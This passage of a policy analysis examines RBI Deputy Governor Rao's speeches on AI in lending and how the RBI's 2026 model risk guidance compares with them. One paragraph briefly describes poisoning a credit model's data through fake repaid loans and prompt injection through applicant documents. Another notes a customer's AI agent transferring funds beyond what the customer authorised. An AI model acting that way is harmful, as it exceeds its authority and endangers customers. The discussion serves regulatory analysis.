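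In July 2025 Rao praised automated credit assessment for cutting administrative costs enough to make small loans practical in remote regions. In September he said that humans should be responsible for decisions, and that AI should support human decisions rather than replace them. These positions are hard to combine, because much of the saving comes from not paying a person to look at each application.

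The hypothetical lender made ₹264,000 from 1,000 applications, or ₹264 per application. If an officer's review costs more than that, reviewing every application would wipe out the profit. The lender would then have to charge more, make only bigger loans or give up on these customers. It could also tell officers to spend only two minutes on each file, but that would be the rubber-stamping Rao warned about.

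One solution is to read "responsible" as "accountable". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes between a human *in* the loop, who approves each decision, a human *on* the loop, who monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and a human *over* the loop, who sets its aims and reviews overall results. A lender can combine these roles according to the stakes. If 100 of the 1,000 applicants are close to the cut-off, reviewing only those 100 at ₹300 each costs ₹30,000 and leaves most of the profit. HIIG, a German research institute, found human judgement indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases.

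This is probably the most workable reading of Rao's position, but it is weaker than what he said in September, because a model would still make most of the decisions. Overall results would not show which of the applicants the model refused were sound borrowers. To find them, the lender would have to review some clear refusals as well, or lend to a few of those applicants and see whether they repay.

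### When lenders share suppliers and models

Rao listed eight risks in September 2025. Model risk and data risk cover the problems above. Third-party dependency, concentration, market correlation and cyber risk could affect many lenders at once. The list also includes fraud and disinformation, and legal uncertainty over copyright.

Third-party dependency means that a lender cannot operate without outside firms, and these firms have suppliers of their own. A bank might rent a credit model from a vendor that runs it on a cloud company's computers and buys data from an aggregator. The bank may not know who all these companies are. Concentration means that many lenders rely on the same few firms. If two banks' vendors use the same cloud company, both banks may stop lending when it fails, even if they thought that using different vendors had spread the risk. Rao noted that some providers supply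 the model, the computers and the data together, which makes them harder to replace.

Rao cited RBI's *Financial Stability Report June 2025* (2025) as evidence of high concentration among providers of "cloud/AI services". The paragraph he cited warns that over-reliance on a few big IT and cloud companies has made it hard for customers to leave them, and that a weakness in one system can spread quickly. But it concerns cyber security in securities markets, does not mention suppliers of AI models, and gives no market shares, so it supports Rao's worry about shared infrastructure better than any claim about shared AI.

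Market correlation can do harm even when no system fails. Suppose three lenders each wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy borrowers. If their errors are independent, all three refuse only 0.1% of these borrowers, but if they share one model, all three refuse the same 10%.

The lenders make 300 wrong refusals per 1,000 sound borrowers in both cases. With independent errors, these fall on 271 people, nearly all of whom can get a loan from another lender. With a shared model, they fall on 100 people, all of whom are refused by every lender. Each lender's error rate is still 10%, so a supervisor who checks the lenders one at a time would see no difference.

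Real lenders fall between these extremes. They already consult the same credit records, so their mistakes overlap even without AI. Most Indian lenders using AI in 2025 had fairly simple systems, and Rao gave no figure for how many shared a model. The danger of identical models was therefore mostly a prediction when he described it.

Rao also worried about sudden shocks. Suppose several lenders' models use the same payment data and all cut credit to small textile firms after a bad month. Firms that could have survived by refinancing would then default, making the models' predictions look correct. Rao expected similar effects in trading, where models selling at the same time could push prices down and trigger more selling.

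The RBI has since repeated the warning about suppliers and extended it to AI. In September 2026 Deputy Governor Rohit Jain said that reliance on a few cloud, technology and model providers, often with overlapping data, "could transmit disruption or error across many institutions at the same time", according to Bloomberg's *RBI sees common technology providers as financial stability risk* (2026). He added that automated systems work so fast that lenders must catch small mistakes early. The RBI's concern is now more specific, but there is little new public evidence for it, and the Bloomberg report includes no measure of how concentrated the suppliers are.

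AI could also threaten Indian finance through a fall in share prices, which could hurt even banks that don't use AI. Rao did not discuss this risk in this context. In its June 2026 stability report, the RBI warned of a possible fall in AI-linked shares after big technology firms had sharply increased their borrowing, according to The Week's *What the latest RBI Financial Stability Report says about the Indian economy* (2026).

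### Cyberattack, deepfakes and copyright

AI gives attackers new ways to attack a bank. Rao mentioned corrupted training data and adversarial attacks, in which someone designs an input to fool a model. A gang could corrupt the data by taking out many small loans under false names and repaying them all, so that the model learns to rate people with that profile as low risk. The gang could then borrow heavily and disappear. In the 2023 speech Rao had also mentioned prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. This is a particular danger when banks use AI to read applicants' documents, as he later recommended, because the applicants supply the text.

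Banks and NBFCs seem to share the concern. In an RBI survey, they ranked AI-enabled attacks as the biggest cyber risk of the next 12 months, Outlook Money reported. The ranking reflects their fears rather than actual losses. The survey also found that they depend heavily on outside firms for cyber security, so an attack on one security company could expose many of its customers.

Generative AI has made fraud easier too. Deepfakes can imitate a customer's face, voice or documents, and Rao warned that forged credentials may get past traditional checks. This is a problem for remote lending, which often relies on a video or scanned document because the borrower lives far from a branch. Rao hoped that AI would also detect forgeries, but gave no evidence on whether detection was improving as fast as the forgeries were.

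Copyright is the least important of the eight for most lenders. Rao noted that developers often train AI on public material such as news articles and videos, which may infringe the owners' rights. A bank that trains a credit model on its own loan records does not have this problem. It arises mainly with generative tools that banks buy from others, and the developer that copied the material seems more likely to be sued than the bank.

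## Rao's ten expectations and the rules that followed

Rao's first response to these risks came almost three years before the RBI completed its guidance on models. The checklist that Rao gave lenders in December 2023 has ten items:

1. **Fairness:** The algorithm should not discriminate on grounds that are unlawful or considered unethical. Lenders should regularly audit both the algorithm and its results, with some validation from outside.
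2. **Transparency:** Everyone with a stake, including regulators and customers, should know what information goes in and how decisions come out.
3. **Accuracy:** Lenders should use suitable training data, study the mistakes their models make, and reduce both false positives and false negatives.
4. **Consistency:** Lenders should apply the algorithm in the same way across situations, and should not keep changing its parameters to suit particular interests.
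5. **Data privacy:** Lenders should follow data protection rules and keep personal information secure.
6. **Explainability:** Lenders should be able to explain which factors influenced a decision, and should give customers a way to query or dispute it.
7. **Accountability:** It should be clear who is responsible for a model's performance, robustness and fairness.
8. **Robustness:** Lenders should test the model under varied conditions and check that small changes in the data do not swing the result.
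9. **Monitoring and updating:** Lenders should keep checking the model, especially one that goes on learning, and update it as markets change.
10. **Human oversight:** People should deal with complex or ambiguous cases and weigh the ethical questions.

Rao introduced the ten expectations as aspects that lenders "may consider", but several contain "shall" or "must". A bank reading the speech could not easily tell whether it was getting advice or early notice of rules.

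Some of the expectations also conflict, which Rao did not discuss. Accuracy is an example. When the hypothetical lender from the earlier sections used payment records to approve 100 more applicants, its wrong refusals fell from 298 to 208 and its defaults rose from 48 to 58, and the change was profitable. A regulator who wants more people to have credit might accept a different number of extra defaults for each wrong refusal avoided, but "minimise both errors" does not specify that number.

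Fairness and privacy can conflict too. To check whether a model refuses women more often than men, a lender has to know which applicants are women. A bank that has deleted gender from its files to protect privacy, or to look impartial, cannot easily do the audit Rao wanted. A bank could instead have an auditor keep the sensitive data separate from the people who build the model, but Rao did not suggest this.

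### From credit models to all models

The RBI proposed its first rules on 5 August 2024, eight months after the speech. These were draft principles for managing model risk in credit, covering models that lenders use to select borrowers, score them, set prices and provide for losses. PSU Watch's *RBI proposes regulatory principles for management of model risks in credit* correctly called the draft a proposal, but The Statesman's *RBI asks fintech firms, digital payment cos to ensure responsible innovation* presented it as a circular introducing new principles.

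The FREE-AI committee reported a year later, on 13 August 2025. It set out seven principles, which it called sutras: trust is the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. Its 26 recommendations included shared data infrastructure, a place to test new systems, and AI models built in India for finance. The committee also wanted boards to approve AI policies, lenders to report AI incidents, and customers to know when they were dealing with AI. Its most contentious proposal was that supervisors should treat a lender's first mistake leniently if the lender had proper safeguards, though the lender would still be liable for customers' losses.

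"Innovation over restraint" goes further than Rao, who in September 2025 called for "optimistic vigilance", meaning that banks should neither fear AI nor embrace it blindly. His phrase gives banks little guidance, since a bank that approves every small loan automatically and a bank that reviews each one by hand could both claim to follow it.

Rao promised guidelines for models of every kind. He also called for the rules to be proportionate, because lenders differ greatly in size and adopt AI at different paces.

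The RBI published the wider draft on 24 June 2026, more than eight months after Rao left, and gave the public a month to comment. The RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) applies to banks, NBFCs, credit information companies and several other kinds of institution. The final version followed on 3 December and, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026), replaces a chapter on credit risk models in an October 2002 guidance note.

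The draft defines a model broadly enough to include written decision rules and any spreadsheet a lender uses to set interest rates. This seems sensible, since written rules can also discriminate, but it means that a lender with no AI still has models to manage.

### How the guidance compares with the speeches

The guidance sets out responsibilities within a lender in much more detail than Rao's list does. EconoTimes reported most of the final version's main features but did not mention explainability thresholds or fairness assessments, so those two are confirmed only in the June draft.

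| Feature | Rao's speeches | June 2026 draft | December 2026 guidance, as EconoTimes reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board-approved framework | A governance framework, with no mention of the board | Board approves the framework and the lender's appetite for model risk | Confirmed |
| Risk tiers | Supervision in proportion to risk, but no tiers | Tiers based on importance and complexity, with at least yearly review | Confirmed |
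| Independent validation of suppliers' models | Rigorous validation, with nothing specific to suppliers | Lender arranges independent validation even if the supplier has certified the model | Confirmed |
| Explainability thresholds | Clear explanations for regulators and customers | Lender sets its own thresholds, higher for important decisions | Not mentioned |
| Fairness assessment | Regular audits with outside validation | Assessment where a model might treat groups unfairly, then recalibration or redesign | Not mentioned |
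| Power to override or switch off | Human oversight, but no off switch | People can override, suspend or deactivate, including by a "kill switch" | Confirmed, without the phrase "kill switch" |

The tiers determine how closely a lender checks each model. Models in the top tier need approval from the board's risk management committee. Suppose a bank scores its models from 1 to 5 on importance and on complexity, then takes the average. A simple rule that decides half the bank's small loans might score 5 for importance and 1 for complexity, which averages to 3 and puts it in the middle tier. The RBI warned in the draft that low complexity should not lower the rating of a very important model.

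The draft is more permissive on explainability than Rao was. In 2023 he said lenders "shall be able to provide clear explanations", and gave no exceptions. Under the draft, a lender may use a model it cannot fully explain if it compensates with extra testing, closer monitoring, limits on use, or checks on the output before anyone relies on it. This is probably an improvement, since comparing predictions with results can reveal drift that a plausible explanation would hide. The weakness is that each lender sets its own threshold, so two banks renting the same model could disagree about whether it is explainable enough.

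The draft is also more flexible about human review than Rao, who wanted a human in the loop. It also accepts a person who monitors the system and steps in when needed, which makes cheap automated loans possible. Reviewers must have enough expertise to challenge the model, and lenders must consider automation bias and decision fatigue. Telling lenders to consider automation bias will not do much to cure it, since even informed professionals did poorly in the experiments. The requirement to periodically review overrides and near misses is more promising, because a lender that finds no overrides in six months can see that its officers may not be challenging the model.

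Privacy is the only one of Rao's ten expectations with almost no counterpart in the draft, which covers data quality and unauthorised access but not customers' privacy itself. This is probably because India has had a separate data protection law since 2023, which Rao told lenders to follow in the September speech.

### Is the guidance proportionate?

The RBI accepted Rao's principle of proportionality, at least in general terms. The draft states that lenders should manage model risk to suit their size and complexity. Its detailed requirements are stricter. A model's validator must be independent of the people who develop, own or use it. The board's risk committee must give extra oversight to every model from an outside supplier, whatever the model's tier. The Data Security Council of India's *Brief on RBI’s Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026) described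 this kind of oversight as moving AI governance from a technology matter to a board responsibility.

A large bank may need that. But a small co-operative bank is more likely to rent its models than build them, so the committee could have to review everything the bank uses, even a chatbot that only gives branch hours. That would undermine the purpose of having tiers. It could also discourage smaller institutions, which already use the least AI, from trying it.

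Small lenders also have little bargaining power over suppliers. Under the draft, contracts should give the lender enough documentation to validate the model, along with audit rights for the lender and its supervisor. Rao pointed out in 2023 that only a handful of companies in the world have the data to train generative models, and such a company has little reason to open its systems to a co-operative bank in a district town. If a supplier discloses too little, the lender is supposed to identify and reduce the resulting risks, for instance by limiting its use of the model.

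Suppliers' updates can also make a validation report out of date before the risk committee or its delegate sees it. A material change to a model restarts validation, and the lender has to define what counts as material. But the report can take up to three months after completion to reach the committee or its delegate. If the supplier updates the model every month and the lender treats those updates as minor, the report may describe a version the supplier has already replaced.

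### Reasons for refused applicants

Rao wanted lenders to be able to explain decisions to customers. The June draft's definition of explainability requires that the important factors be understandable, but the draft does not require lenders to tell refused applicants why a model turned them down.

The draft gives customers some protection. Under it, lenders should not use models that harm consumers, and their complaints procedures should cover consumer-facing models. Anyone dealing directly with an AI system should be told that it is one and be able to ask for a person. These measures help customers who already suspect a mistake, but a shopkeeper whose application failed because the model misread her tax filing has no particular reason to suspect one.

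The RBI's older fair practices code partly fills this gap by requiring banks to state in writing their main reasons for refusing a loan. But the code predates most machine-learning credit models, and a bank could comply by writing "insufficient creditworthiness", which would not help the shopkeeper find the error. The model guidance would have been a natural place to require banks to give the specific factors, because lenders must already be able to identify them for important decisions. The RBI may have added this requirement in the final version, though EconoTimes did not report one.

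### When lenders act alike

The June draft deals with only part of Rao's worry about market correlation. Under the draft, each lender should consider the risk of depending on a few model providers, including what happens when a provider changes its model. But the draft does not cover lenders refusing the same borrowers or cutting credit at the same time.

Detecting this takes information about many lenders' models at once. Rao seemed to have that in mind when he said that the coming guidelines would extend the RBI's data collection to the AI models lenders use. The FREE-AI committee had also recommended a sector-wide repository to track concentration. The draft requires each lender to keep an inventory of its models, including who developed them and which other models they depend on, but it does not require lenders to send this to the RBI. Collecting these hundreds of separate inventories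 once a year would be a fairly easy way for the RBI to find out how many lenders share a model, and it is surprising that the draft does not provide for it.

### How far the guidance binds lenders

"Guidance" is a weaker word than "Directions", the RBI's term for its binding rules. A lender could read the June draft as advice, because it consists almost entirely of things that lenders "should" do, specifies no penalties, and is overridden by any conflicting Direction.

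It would be taking a risk, though. The US Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other regulators, states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism against a banking organization". The RBI's draft contains no such assurance, and the RBI (2026) called its contents "regulatory expectations" when it announced the draft. A supervisor who finds that a bank has never validated its credit model can presumably still ask why. The RBI may also add firmer rules later, since both versions leave room for further requirements specific to AI.

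### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as moving money, rather than only recommending a decision. The June draft does not mention agents by name. An agent that a bank uses would probably count as a model under the broad definition, and the bank would have to consider its "level of autonomy" when assigning it a tier. The requirements for human oversight and an off switch would also apply.

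An agent that belongs to the customer is a harder case. Deputy Governor Swaminathan Janakiraman discussed it in a speech that the RBI put on its website on 7 December 2026, four days after issuing the guidance. He asked whether a customer who tells an AI assistant to analyse the month's spending has also authorised it to buy something or transfer funds. If the assistant does either with the customer's real credentials, the bank may be unable to distinguish the transaction from one the customer wanted. According to Prokerala's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), Swaminathan said this requires banks to "think beyond conventional model governance". Banks would have to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and let customers monitor the agent or withdraw its authority.

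This is a strong objection to relying on model guidance alone. The draft covers models that a lender uses, not the customer's assistant. The bank did not choose the assistant, cannot validate it and has no contract with its developer. The periodic output reviews that the draft requires for the bank's own systems would also come too late to stop a payment to a fraudster.

### The RBI's tone in 2026

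Swaminathan had sounded more hopeful, though still fairly measured, in April 2026, when he said that AI could help improve credit delivery and contribute meaningfully to fraud detection. The December speech put more weight on responsibility. He said that institutions can delegate tasks to technology but not responsibility for the consequences.

Governor Sanjay Malhotra was warmer about AI. On 11 August 2026 he said that it could speed up financial inclusion and urged banks to shape their use of it "with intent" (IANS, 2026). TechRadar's *India central bank head says AI can approve loans* quotes him describing AI as a capability to harness responsibly and "not merely as a risk to be contained". But he thought that banks would succeed with AI only if they understood it and maintained accountability, according to Free Press Journal's *RBI Governor Sanjay Malhotra Says AI Success For Banks Depends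 On Accountability* (2026).

The two men seem to agree on most things. Swaminathan was in charge of supervision in 2025, and his department had to find out what went wrong at banks, so he had good reason to dwell on accountability. Malhotra's message is close to Rao's "optimistic vigilance", but somewhat more optimistic.

### Did the speeches shape the rules?

The order of events suggests that Rao's speeches influenced the rules. His ten expectations came before the 2024 draft, and in September 2025 he announced the wider guidance that the RBI later issued. But as a Deputy Governor, he may just have been reporting work that was already under way. When he described the aims of the new rules, he cited the RBI's annual report for 2024-25, so at least some of the thinking was in print before he spoke. When the RBI published the June draft, it traced the work to the 2024 draft and the FREE-AI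 report and mentioned no speech. Institutions rarely credit speeches, so the omission is only weak evidence against Rao's influence.

The content gives somewhat better evidence. Fairness, accountability and robustness appear in so many sets of AI principles that finding them in both Rao's list and the guidance proves little. Adoption of Rao's less common proposals, such as outside validation of fairness audits or explanations that customers can understand, would be stronger evidence, but the June draft contains neither. Rao's list also lacks the draft's risk tiers, independent validation of suppliers' models and off switch.

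Rao probably had more influence through his job than through his speeches. He oversaw the Department of Regulation when the RBI published the 2024 draft, and the same department collected comments on the 2026 draft. He may have pushed for these rules, changed them or only approved what the staff brought him, and the public documents do not show which.
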